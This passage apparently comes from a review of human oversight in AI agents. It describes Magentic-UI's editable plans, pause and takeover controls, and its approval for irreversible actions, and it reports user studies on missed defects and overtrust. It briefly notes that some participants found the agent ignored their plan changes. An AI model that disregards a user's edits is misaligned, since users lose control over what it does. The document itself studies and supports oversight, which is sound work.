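*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft that lets the user revise the plan after work has begun. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary English. The user can edit the list or request changes in a message, and the agent doesn't start work until she accepts it. During the work she can pause the agent, change later steps, or take over its browser. If the agent needs a new plan, it has to get her approval again. She can save a plan that worked, edit it, and reuse it for similar tasks.

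Commercial products were already starting to use the idea. Mozannar and colleagues mention the clarifying questions in OpenAI's Deep Research and the editable plans in GitHub Copilot Workspace. In *Cocoa*, Feng, August and colleagues (2024) put the plan in a shared document where a scientist and an agent can each carry out some of the steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists joint planning as one of four kinds of oversight work that software developers do with their agents.

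On 162 test questions, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user commented on plans and helped when the agent asked, but it also supplied the final answer in the 18% of cases where the agent gave none. Better plans therefore can't account for all of the gain.

Twelve people also tried the system. Many edited plans before accepting them, mostly to add their own preferences, but some found that the agent ignored their changes. Others noticed a problem but did not correct it. One saw that the agent was looking for an aquarium's prices somewhere other than its official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

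Other users may not notice the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. When they missed the defect, they were often highly confident, and many of their checks were too generic to reveal it. For the aquarium prices, a tool could name the source and prompt the user to check whether it is the official one, which is more useful than a general reminder to check the result.

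Four of the twelve participants wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. That works for a search or a calculation, but an agent can't take back an email or a payment. Magentic-UI therefore sorts possible actions in advance. It always asks the user for approval before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart.
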